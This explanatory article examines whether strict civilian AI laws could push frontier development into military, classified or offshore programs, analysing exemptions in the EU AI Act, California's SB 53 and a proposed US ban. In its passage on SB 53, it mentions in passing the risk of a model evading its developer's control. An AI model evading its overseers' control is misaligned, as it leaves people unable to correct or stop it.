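# Could strict civilian AI rules push frontier development into military, state or offshore programs?

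## What is the displacement claim, and who has made it?

In debates over AI policy, displacement means that restricted work moves to places or programs the restriction does not reach. The displacement claim is that under strict rules for civilian AI companies, the most dangerous development would continue in defence programs outside the rules, in classified government projects, in countries with lighter laws, or in hiding. People who make the claim usually add that fewer outsiders could watch the work once it had moved. Critics of taxes, pollution limits and drug laws raise the same objection. The AI version took detailed shape in 2023, during an argument over whether to pause the training of large models. It matters more now that legislators have begun to write bills that would ban some development outright.

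### Frontier models, their makers and the rules

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at its time. Nobody can measure a model's capability before it exists, so policy writers often use training compute as a proxy, meaning the computing power used to train the model, mostly on specialised chips in data centres. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats systems as frontier if they may threaten national security and use more training compute than any before them, which was about 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at the time. Training on this scale needs huge, visible infrastructure and a regular supply of the newest chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain, so the paper argues that international governance can focus on five to ten companies.

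The largest frontier AI developers are American. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Chinese companies are close behind in quality. In March 2026 the top American model led the top Chinese one by 2.7 percent, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index*. Quartz, reporting on the same index, gave 50 notable American releases in 2025 and 30 Chinese ones. But China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

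A rule can apply at different stages of a model's life. The developer first trains the model by running a learning algorithm over vast amounts of data. Its own staff then use the model, often for months, before any public release. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, call this internal deployment and define it as making a system available only inside the organisation that built it. The in-house version can be much less restrained than the public one. Staff may use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may let them write code or launch training runs. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before releasing it, and that a company could keep a model to itself permanently.

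Displacement depends heavily on the stage at which a rule applies. A rule that applies only from release gives a developer little reason to move, since it can still train models and use them in house without releasing them. A rule on training removes that option, so it would give a determined developer a strong reason to leave the country or look for a sponsor exempt from the rule.

Civilian regulation covers the rules that bind companies, universities and private individuals, not the orders that govern a state's own armed forces and intelligence agencies. So far it mostly requires disclosure. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to send the state confidential risk summaries and to report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and neither law prohibits anyone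 from training a model.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development and bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying, even internally, a system with any one of six "precursor" traits. The first trait, as Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) notes, is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and the sponsors describe today's models as able to automate such research. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports a British bill with the same aim. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also proposed legislation to slow advanced AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). None of these proposals is law, so the strong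 form of the displacement claim has not been tested directly.

### Three routes out of a rule's reach

Work could escape by exemption, by state substitution or by relocation.

Displacement through an exemption involves the least movement. A law restricts companies but, like some existing laws, has a national-security carve-out that exempts military, defence or intelligence work. A defence ministry can then pay a company for work it may not do for other customers, and the same engineers might do that work in the same building.

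State substitution means that a government starts its own project because private industry can no longer supply what it wants. This is difficult because the government has to find chips, money and above all researchers, most of whom now work for the companies that the rule has stopped. If it succeeds, the program may well be classified, meaning that its existence, content or results are legally secret.

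Relocation means moving the work underground or to a permissive jurisdiction, a country with much lighter rules on frontier AI. The people don't have to move with the computing. Two of the five largest developers already train on rented machines, and an engineer can direct a rented machine in another country from home.

Real cases would mix these three routes. A foreign government that attracts a laboratory with money and chips is offering relocation and building a state capability at once. A company may also respond to a rule on release by keeping its best model in house. This fits none of the three routes, since nothing has moved, but it has a similar effect because outsiders lose sight of the model. Kwon and Casper found this gap in a 2025 federal bill, which cannot be enforced until a company releases a system externally. Legislators can narrow such a gap by naming internal use in the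 text, as California and New York did, without needing authority over other countries or defence ministries.

### Belrose's predictions in 2023

In March 2023 an open letter with thousands of signatures asked AI companies to stop training their largest models for six months. That September Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate on pausing AI. The participants all thought AI was dangerous, but according to Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023), they agreed on little else except roughly what a successful pause would need. Participating governments would have to ban models above some size (for example, those trained with more compute than GPT-4), track high-performance chips at home, and refuse to export them to countries that stayed out.

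Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued against a pause in an essay for the debate, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. Belrose thought a treaty binding every government able to build powerful AI was unachievable, and predicted that if the United States and only some allies paused, much of the result would be displacement. Illegal laboratories would appear inside the pausing countries and train their models remotely on hardware in countries that had not paused, presumably with less care for safety than legal laboratories. The least safety-conscious researchers would go to work for laboratories abroad, some of them remotely. Governments outside the pause would court AI investment and research, hoping to get ahead while they could.

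Other predictions concern the pause itself. Companies would get around it without moving abroad by exploiting the definition of a frontier model, for instance by building systems that have fewer parameters than GPT-4 but use them more efficiently. This is regulatory arbitrage, restructuring an activity so that lighter rules apply. Enforcement would get harder every year as training hardware became cheaper and smaller. As other countries caught up, political pressure to lift the pause would grow. Lifting it in a hurry would be dangerous, because everyone would rush at once to use the better hardware that had accumulated in the meantime.

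The argument depends heavily on who moves. Belrose expects it to be the people a regulator would least like to lose sight of, so even a small amount of displaced work could be bad. Alexander makes a related point about pauses in general, that the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey. Selection of this kind is plausible, but it assumes that character determines who leaves, and a researcher might equally leave for a better salary or more computing power.

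Belrose did not estimate how much work would move, admitted that parts of the picture were probably wrong, and based the rest on how people and governments have behaved before. The foreign-compute prediction also depends on countries outside the pause having enough advanced chips and being willing to rent them out, which the other debaters' export ban was meant to prevent. Some advocates of a pause would be glad to see research go underground, because they think small hidden teams cannot publish, raise money or sell a product. Belrose's list of escape routes includes illegal laboratories, foreign employers and foreign governments, but no exempt defence programs.

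The displacement claim is often confused with the argument that restricting AI at home would let rivals get ahead. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus opposed the Sanders and Casar bill partly on this ground, writing in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that a permanent, unilateral ban would be "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents the industry's version, in which a pause in American development would only hand power to adversaries. This argument would hold even if no researchers, chips or money moved, because Chinese laboratories would continue their existing work. Displacement requires the restricted work itself to move elsewhere. A critic of regulation can believe both claims, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

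### Bostrom's list and his three kinds of pause

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the clearest short statement of the military route. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper, Bostrom (2026) asks when AI far beyond human ability should arrive if only the interests of people now alive count. Under many settings of his models, the best course is to move quickly until such a system is within reach, then pause briefly before deploying it in full. The models assume that someone can choose the arrival date. Bostrom knows that nobody can, so he lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm.

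Three of the fourteen involve displacement, while others, such as a recession or a pause that comes too early and discredits the idea, do not. First, work may continue elsewhere, underground or among "less scrupulous actors or less cooperative states", which is close to Belrose's forecast. Second, some signatories to an international agreement may be tempted to cheat by running covert programs. Third, a pause may exempt national security, which would push AI work from the civilian sector into the military.

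Bostrom expects four harms from that last possibility. The work may put more emphasis on destructive uses. It may have less transparency and democratic oversight. There may be a greater risk that someone uses AI to stage a coup or concentrate power. And efforts at alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, would "perhaps" be less competent.

The four harms would need different kinds of evidence. One can check whether a defence program discloses less than a company by looking at law and practice. The claim that its alignment researchers would be worse is a guess about staffing, and Bostrom marks it as one. He gives the whole item two sentences and doesn't argue for it, which is reasonable in a list he describes as brief, but a reader cannot cite the paper as evidence that any of these harms would happen. Bostrom also writes that the analysis implies no particular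 policy. In a note above the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that a verdict on timing would have to weigh important factors the paper leaves out.

More useful for the displacement question is what he does next, which is to separate three kinds of pause.

In one scenario, the leading developer voluntarily slows down and spends its lead on extra precautions. No law restricts anyone, so developers have no rules to escape, and the pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive but concedes that the opportunity is small, since it is unclear who leads and any lead amounts to a few months.

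In another, a government imposes a moratorium. This raises the risks of militarisation, of a self-coup (in which leaders already in office use their position to seize more power), and of the pause outlasting its purpose. A softer version would allow development once a system had met safety standards. Bostrom thinks this might be better in theory but doubts that anyone could write the criteria precisely enough.

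The remaining kind is an international prohibition. He thinks that one covering all new frontier systems, with effective verification, might avoid some of the dangers that a national moratorium with a carve-out makes worse, including militarisation. But he warns that the prohibition might become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere, and that the enforcement system might itself move towards tyranny. Without tight enforcement, AI development would continue only in the least cooperative states and in the secret programs of signatories who cheat. He also mentions a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China, if they were equally advanced, would suspend large training runs for a fixed time and perhaps let inspectors confirm that the biggest data centres were idle.

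So for Bostrom the harm depends on who pauses and what the rule exempts. His military scenario requires a national rule that exempts the military. A moratorium that also bound the defence ministry would avoid the objection that it moved the work into the army, but it would face others, chiefly doubt that any government would agree to it.

### What would confirm the claim

The displacement claim is true only if strict civilian rules cause frontier development to move, and that development ends up under less oversight than it had before.

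The first condition requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the rules. Without that comparison, it is easy to confirm the claim by mistake. Armed forces want AI for targeting, logistics and intelligence whether or not governments regulate civilian AI, so a defence contract signed the month after a new law is not evidence of displacement if the ministry would have signed it anyway. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017, and 80 percent in the last year alone. Congress passed no pause in that time, but if it had passed one in 2024, somebody would surely have cited the figure as proof that the pause caused a brain drain.

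Better evidence would be a company that cancels a training run at home and starts an equivalent one abroad, or a laboratory whose restricted project reappears under a defence contract with the same staff. Timing and a comparison with a similar country that did not adopt the rule also help. The rule has displaced work only if the new work replaces the old, so a military program that grows while civilian work stops is not an example if it would have grown at the same pace without the rule.

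The leakage share is the fraction of restricted work that reappears beyond the rule's reach. If a rule stops ten training runs and three of them turn up elsewhere, the share is 30 percent. Neither Belrose nor Bostrom estimates it. Evidence that one laboratory has left shows only that the share is above zero, which few supporters of regulation would deny.

The second condition concerns who can see the work and who can stop it. If a developer moves to a country with equally demanding inspectors, the claim's warning has not come true. A classified program hides its work from the public and the press, but officials and legislators with clearance may see much of it, possibly more than any regulator now sees inside a private company. Oversight after a move has to be compared with the oversight the company actually had, which is often limited under today's disclosure laws.

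## Which AI laws exempt military and national-security work?

Most AI laws now in force leave out at least some military or national-security work. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems that serve only defence or national security. California's SB 53 partly exempts work for the federal government. China's rules on generative AI have no military exemption, but they cover only services offered to the public, which leaves out most military work. The American bill that would go furthest, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would apply to any "person or entity", and it is unclear whether that includes the Pentagon.

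The wording of these exemptions determines how easily a company could continue restricted work by taking a defence contract. Some are much narrower than the phrase "military exemption" suggests.

### Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems "where and in so far" they are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to any type of entity, including private contractors. It also covers systems that are not on the EU market if their output is used in the EU only for these purposes, so a European army can use the results of a model that runs abroad without bringing the model under the act. *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), a Verfassungsblog essay by the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, traces the clause to the last stage of the negotiations over the act.

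The EU AI Act's military and national-security exemption covers only systems used exclusively for those purposes. A targeting system that a contractor builds for an army and sells to nobody else is outside the act. If the contractor also sells it to police forces, the act applies to it as it would to any civilian product.

Under Recital 24 of the EU AI Act, part of the preamble that courts use to interpret the articles, the act applies if somebody uses a military system for civilian, humanitarian or policing purposes, even temporarily. Whoever changed the use must make sure the system complies. A company that markets a dual-use system (one with both civilian and military uses) from the start must also comply, but the armed forces' military use of that system remains exempt. The armed forces can also buy an ordinary civilian product and adapt it for military use without coming under the act.

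Military users are exempt whatever they buy, but a seller gets the exemption only by giving up civilian sales of that system in Europe. The Verfassungsblog essay concludes that building AI solely for national security to avoid the EU AI Act might not be profitable. It also expects companies that serve both markets to develop a compliant version and a noncompliant one. That prediction seems too strong, since a company could sell one compliant version to everybody.

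The point about profit depends on how strict the civilian rules are. The AI Act mostly requires the makers of large models to document, test and report, which costs far less than losing the civilian market. A law that stopped civilian development altogether would remove that market and leave exempt defence customers as the only ones.

### Systems and models

The AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose AI models and another for AI systems, which are products built around a trained model, such as a chatbot or a targeting tool. Frontier developers make both, but the rules written with them in mind are mostly those on models. Every maker of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For the most capable models, which the act presumes to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the maker must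 also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

The defence exclusion in Article 2(3) mentions only "AI systems". Nearby exclusions for scientific research and for development before a product reaches the market mention "AI systems or AI models". A lawyer could reasonably argue that legislators deliberately left models out of the defence exclusion, so a company supplying a model to a defence ministry would still have to meet the obligations for models.

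There are arguments on the other side too. Article 2(3) also provides that the act does not affect member states' powers over national security, whatever type of entity they entrust with the task, and a company working for a ministry could claim to be such an entity. It would be odd to exempt a secret weapons system but require its supplier to publish a summary of its training data. The duties on models begin only when a company places a model on the market, which a ministry that trains one for its own use has not done. A company that supplies a single ministry under contract probably has, because the act counts any commercial supply for use in the EU, paid or free.

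The exemption is clearer for a finished military product than for the frontier model inside it, so a company could not be sure that a defence contract would let it avoid European oversight of its largest models.

### The argument that the exception departs from EU case law

The Court of Justice of the EU has long held that courts must read security exceptions to EU law strictly. In 2020 it ruled on a challenge by La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group, to rules requiring telecoms companies to retain customer data, and held that the national-security exception covers only what the state does by itself. EU law applies once a government imposes obligations on private companies in a field that EU law touches.

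Member states then tried to write a broader exception, covering both public and private actors, into a proposed regulation on electronic privacy, which never passed. Article 2(3) of the AI Act repeats that exception almost word for word. According to the Verfassungsblog essay, the exception "arguably" contradicts the court's rulings, which are part of the EU's primary law and so override ordinary regulations such as the Act.

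The essay does not address an obvious reply, that the 2020 ruling concerned states trying to escape EU legislation that already covered the matter. The ruling does not imply that the EU must extend every new law as far as the treaties allow. If the European Parliament and the member states were free not to regulate AI at all, they were presumably free to exempt its military uses, including work by private suppliers. The essay's argument is stronger if Article 2(3) describes where EU powers end than if it is simply a choice about what to regulate, and the text has elements of both. If the court adopted the essay's view, private suppliers would lose the exemption, and only work that a government does itself would remain outside the act.

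A more practical difficulty is telling national security, which is exempt, from public security, which is not. The court has defined both in terms of much the same interests, and terrorism can fall under either. It separates them by seriousness and timing. Threats to national security are grave and either present or foreseeable, while threats to public security are general and permanent. According to the essay, a company cannot apply that test when it puts a product on the market because it doesn't yet know which threats its customer will face.

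Data protection law also limits the exemption's effect. It has its own national-security exception, but the 2020 ruling confines that exception to purely governmental activity. If a private company collected the personal data that a system relies on, EU data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights still apply to the system. The only systems fully outside these rules are those that process no personal data, or only data about people outside the EU. Frontier models are trained on vast amounts of text, much of it about identifiable people, so a company training one for a European ministry would find it hard to avoid these rules.

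### California's three provisions

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defers to the federal government in three places.

The first is the definition of "catastrophic risk", on which most of the act depends. It means a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, certain crimes or cyberattacks that the model commits without meaningful human supervision, or the model evading its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes risk from "lawful activity of the federal government", so a developer doesn't have to assess the risks of the Pentagon's lawful use of its model, and an employee who warns about those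 risks loses one of the act's grounds for protection against retaliation.

The exclusion covers the government's activity and does not mention the developer's, so the risk that a company's own staff lose control of a model while training it for the Pentagon would still seem to count. Developers must also report some incidents whether or not the risk was "catastrophic" in the act's sense. If a developer discovers that loss of control of its model has killed or injured someone, it must tell the state, and that part of the incident definition has no exemption for federal customers.

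Under a second provision, the act does not apply "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer. Because the conflict must be strict, a contract that merely makes disclosure awkward would not be enough. But the parties write the contract themselves. If an agency and a company agree that nobody may disclose a model's existence, that term strictly conflicts with the duty to publish a report on the model, and the duty no longer applies to that extent. The clause also covers contracts with civilian agencies. However, a developer that supplies the Pentagon through a cloud company or a defence contractor has no contract with a federal entity, so on the plain wording it could not use the clause.

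The last of the three lets developers black out parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or U.S. national security. Developers must describe the kind of redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Outsiders can therefore usually see that something is missing, and the full version will still exist if an investigator obtains the power to demand it during those five years.

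Under the US Constitution, California could not have regulated the Pentagon's own work. A state may not regulate the federal government directly or single out federal contractors for worse treatment. In 2022 the Supreme Court struck down a Washington State law for singling out contractors, because it made compensation claims easier only for workers on a federal nuclear clean-up. States can still apply general rules to companies with federal contracts. The same limits apply to New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, whatever exemptions they contain. Only Congress can pass a civilian AI law that also binds the US armed forces.

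### One model, first for a ministry and then for civilians

Suppose a company in California with more than $500 million in annual revenue trains a general-purpose model for a European defence ministry, using 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A year later it starts selling the same model to banks and hospitals. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 forbids this, but they attach different duties to each stage.

During training the company has few duties under the EU's AI Act, which leaves out research and development before a model reaches the market. It may have to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations, but whether that applies to a model meant only for a ministry depends on the unsettled question about systems and models. California's duties begin when training begins, because SB 53 treats anyone who starts training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations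 as a frontier developer. The company must publish and follow a safety framework and, by default every three months, send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using the model in house.

When the company then delivers the model, Europe exempts the ministry's intelligence or targeting system, but the company's duties as the model's maker are again uncertain. In California, delivery counts as deployment, which SB 53 defines as making a model available to a third party for use. The company must publish a transparency report with summaries of its risk assessments by the delivery date, unless the ministry received the model mainly to help develop or evaluate it.

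California's three exemptions would do little for a company selling to a European ministry, because they all concern the United States. The ministry is not part of the federal government, its contract doesn't override the act, and the company could not cite the ministry's national security as a reason to redact. The company would have to rely on trade secrets or one of the other grounds. If the customer were the Pentagon, it could leave out the risks of the Pentagon's own lawful use, redact for national security, and stop publishing wherever the contract strictly required secrecy.

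Once civilian sales begin, the company is clearly placing a general-purpose model on the European market, so it owes all the duties on models, including those for the most capable ones. Any product it builds for the banks and hospitals is an ordinary AI system, but if the act classes the use as high-risk, heavier duties apply as they come into force. The ministry's own use stays exempt.

In California, the same sale might not change the company's obligations. A developer must publish a report when it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one, and this model was deployed a year earlier. If the company altered the model for civilians, for instance by training it to refuse certain requests, it would probably have to publish a new report. The act does not address a case where a Pentagon contract had blocked the original report and the company then sold the model unaltered.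 One could argue either that the duty revives once the contract no longer conflicts with the act or that the model is no longer new.

### The Council of Europe's convention and China's measures

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a Framework Convention on AI for signature in 2024. The convention excludes national defence entirely. States also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still respect international human rights law and democratic institutions. According to the Verfassungsblog essay, the carve-out is particularly hard to justify because the European Convention on Human Rights, which the same organisation oversees, has no such exclusion. States therefore remain liable under the older treaty if their security services use AI in ways that violate human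 rights. These provisions have little effect on displacement because the AI convention does not restrict model training.

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who offers such services to the public in mainland China. They explicitly exclude companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. An army laboratory is exempt for the same reason as a bank that uses a model only for its own staff. A Chinese company could avoid the measures without a military sponsor by keeping its model in house or selling it only abroad.

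### Would the proposed American ban bind the Pentagon?

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the only text here that would forbid development, so its scope matters most to the claim that strict civilian rules would push development elsewhere. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Act would impose an immediate pause on systems trained on 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI.

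*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, says that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence. Reason reports that the ban on systems with precursor traits begins "no person". The summary does not exempt or mention the armed forces, and it leaves open whether a federal agency counts as a person or an entity.

American courts usually presume that "person" in a federal statute does not include the federal government, unless the statute shows otherwise. In 2019 the Supreme Court applied this presumption in holding that the Postal Service was not a "person" entitled to challenge a patent under a 2011 law. In 1937, however, it held that a ban on intercepting telephone calls, which also began "no person", applied to federal agents. "Entity" is broader than "person" and might help a court find that the government is covered. The penalties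 suggest that the sponsors mainly had private offenders in mind, since entities would face what the summary calls "the corporate death penalty" and individuals up to 20 years in prison.

Congress has dealt with this kind of question explicitly before. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms they propose to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons under the Atomic Energy Act. That act defines "person" to include government agencies other than the one responsible for the weapons. Without a similar definition, the starting point would be the presumption that "person" excludes the government.

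If the ban did not cover government agencies, it would still bind defence contractors, which are companies, even while they worked for the Pentagon. Companies therefore could not keep developing models by taking military contracts. The government could continue only by building models with its own staff, which would be much harder, and those staff might themselves be "persons" under the 1937 reasoning.

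The licensing provisions fit military work badly in any case. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes rules under which firms would submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment. A classified model would never be deployed publicly. A 2025 U.S. Senate bill, S. 2938, is similarly limited. It would bar any person from deploying an advanced system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce" without first complying with its requirements. An agency that built a model for itself and never sold it would have a good argument that the bill did not apply. Congress can also legislate for the military directly. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), proposed by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, addresses the Defense Department's own use of AI.

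### Why legislators write carve-outs

The EU exempts military and national-security AI mainly because it has only the powers its member states have given it, and the Treaty on European Union leaves national security as each state's sole responsibility. Recital 24 of the AI Act adds that public international law is a more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The limits on EU powers do not apply to national parliaments, and nothing in the AI Act prevents them from binding their own defence ministries.

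Secrecy is the other usual reason for these exemptions. A published assessment of a military model could reveal its capabilities and safeguards to an adversary, and a civilian regulator may have few staff with clearance to read the original. This is a good argument against publication but a weaker one against oversight, since even SB 53 protects sensitive material. The summaries that developers send to the Office of Emergency Services are exempt from public-records requests, and only staff with a specific need may read them.

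Critics of the EU exemption, including the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, the European Disability Forum and the Center for Democracy and Technology, worry more about how much a government might call national security than about military use. According to the Verfassungsblog essay, they fear that authorities could invoke the exception to use intrusive AI in areas such as border management, and member states have no common definition of national security that would prevent this. The essay cites the scandal over Pegasus, a spyware program, in which governments invoked national security to avoid EU oversight. This objection concerns abuse of power and would hold even if no company moved its work, but it matters for displacement because a vaguer category would let a willing government exempt more work.

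The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argues that civilian rules affect defence despite such carve-outs. The essay gives some reasons to agree. Useful AI typically starts with commercial providers and reaches military systems later, and security agencies may lack the money and capacity to develop it without industry. When an exempt ministry buys a commercial model, its maker has already documented, tested and perhaps restricted it for civilian regulators, and the price includes the cost of that work. A moratorium would make the dependence on industry greater. The carve-out would still let the ministry use new models, but no company would be making them for the civilian market, so the ministry would have to pay for the development itself or go without.

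## Do strict rules drive AI companies abroad?

Strict rules have so far affected where AI companies sell their models much more than where they build them. Companies have released some products late in Europe, withheld others, and threatened to do more. None of the large American developers has moved its main research abroad to escape a law. Britain comes closest to a case of displaced training, but copyright law is only one of the likely causes. The American government also has the legal power to stop a developer that decided to leave from moving its chips, money and trained models abroad.

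### Late and missing releases in Europe

The most systematic evidence is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. GovAI compared the availability of 375 large language model releases in the EU and the UK with their availability in the United States, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any gap. The releases were by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11 percent arrived late or never in the EU, compared with 7 percent in the UK.

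The researchers list 68 delays and non-releases. They apparently count the EU and the UK separately, since 11 percent of 375 (about 41) and 7 percent of 375 (about 26) add up to roughly that total. They tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation. Nine of the other 12 had different main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages.

Most of the regulatory cases involved data protection law, especially its limits on training with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video faced more obstacles than text models. After leaving the EU, Britain kept broadly the same data protection law but had fewer delays. GovAI thinks this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applies to language models. If so, companies were reacting to uncertainty at least as much as to strictness.

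Delays also depended heavily on the company. Meta delayed or withheld about 26 percent of its releases in the EU and 15 percent in the UK, the highest rates of the four companies. The UK never waited for the model that ranked highest at the time on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, but European developers could build on that model from the same day as American developers.

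Delays have become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market, although they gave a few models only to selected organisations. GovAI suggests that companies have built up their compliance departments and that regulators have made the rules clearer. It adds that American national-security policy may now be a bigger barrier to European access than European regulation is.

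The AI Act is among the laws that companies most often blame for late releases, according to Euronews (2026), but the study it reported on found no strong evidence that the act had delayed any. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) attributes delays to the GDPR instead. It is still early to conclude that the act does not delay releases, because its duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 and overlap with only the last ten months of the data. Regulators could not enforce those duties until August 2026, after the data end.

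Early evidence from after that date suggests patchy compliance. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* checked whether companies had published the training data summaries that the act requires. Twenty were missing, and many of the others were very hard to find. A company that keeps selling its model in Europe without publishing a summary is breaking the law without leaving the market.

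There are two other reasons for caution about the GovAI figures. First, the public sources behind them will often be the company's own explanation, and a company would rather blame a regulator than admit that its product wasn't ready. Second, and more important for displacement, the study records where companies offered finished models for sale, not where they trained them. A model that reached Paris three months late was trained where its maker would have trained it anyway, so the delay was a loss for Europeans but didn't move any research somewhere less visible.

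### Threats to leave

In May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience in London, "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating" (Gizmodo). According to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023), he also told journalists the current draft would be "overregulating", but that he had heard it was going to be pulled back. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

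The threat looks like a bargaining move made while the law was still being negotiated. OpenAI has since signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary guide to meeting the act's duties, as have Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic, according to the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The threat may still have been serious, because the law that passed was not the draft Altman had complained about. But even if OpenAI had carried it out, the company would only have stopped serving European customers and would have kept developing its models in the same American laboratories.

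A more considered version of the warning appears in OpenAI's *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025), a response to British plans for a new copyright exception covering AI training. OpenAI wrote that companies choose where to train models based on regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost and ease of compliance, and that researchers gather where training happens. It also warned that if Britain required more disclosure than other countries, developers would probably "deprioritize the market". Only the first point concerns displacement, because the second is about where companies sell models, not where they build them.

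American AI companies were making similar points to their own government. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" would drive development to places with minimal oversight. Anthropic told Washington that American developers might have to relocate overseas, but because of an electricity shortage rather than strict rules.

In April 2026 OpenAI did pause an investment in Britain, a data-centre project called Stargate UK with Nvidia and the British cloud company Nscale. The project was to start with 8,000 AI chips in north-east England and could have grown to 31,000, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). OpenAI said it would go ahead when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed. The Next Web identifies the regulation as copyright law. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs*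 (2026) adds that the company was limiting its spending ahead of a stock-market listing, which would be reason enough to pause the project.

OpenAI has kept researchers in Britain. In early 2025 it described its research and engineering staff there as small. Computing's *UK AI ambitions hit as OpenAI pauses major Stargate investment* reports that when OpenAI paused the data centre, it called London its largest international research hub. Copyright law had not changed in the meantime, so the prediction that talent would move to where models are trained has not come true at OpenAI, at least so far.

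### Does regulation cost enough to make companies move?

These warnings assume that complying with safety and data rules is expensive or slow enough to affect where a company works. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls this the "low drag" assumption in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* and argues that it is mostly false.

His best evidence on location comes from another legal scholar, Anu Bradford. Europe has fewer large technology companies than the United States. Bradford thinks shallow and fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour law explain much more of this gap than data protection and competition laws, which people often blame. She accepts that the data protection and competition laws cost money, particularly for small firms, but if she is right about the gap, repealing them would not bring many companies back.

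Abiri also points out that the supposed havens have their own rules. China has required security assessments for public generative AI services since 2023. Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while regulators finished their assessment. Later Chinese models mostly passed within weeks, once companies knew what paperwork to file.

He also argues that good rules can save time. IBM reports that adopting common standards for recording where data came from reduced its clearance time for outside data by 58 percent. Firms that tested new products under supervision in the British financial regulator's "sandbox" got authorisation 40 percent faster than usual. The median review time for new drugs in the United States fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress gave the regulator more money and fixed deadlines.

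The examples are weak evidence about frontier AI, though. The drug figures compare a slow regulator with a faster one, and IBM is describing its own program. The British regulator chose which firms entered the sandbox, so those firms may have been better prepared than others. Abiri concedes that badly designed rules do harm, and cites the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, which raised banks' costs by over $50 billion a year. None of his examples is a rule that forbids the product. His argument works well against the claim that disclosure laws like California's drive companies away, but it has little bearing on a moratorium, because a developer would have to stop however efficiently it complied.

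### Copyright and training in Britain

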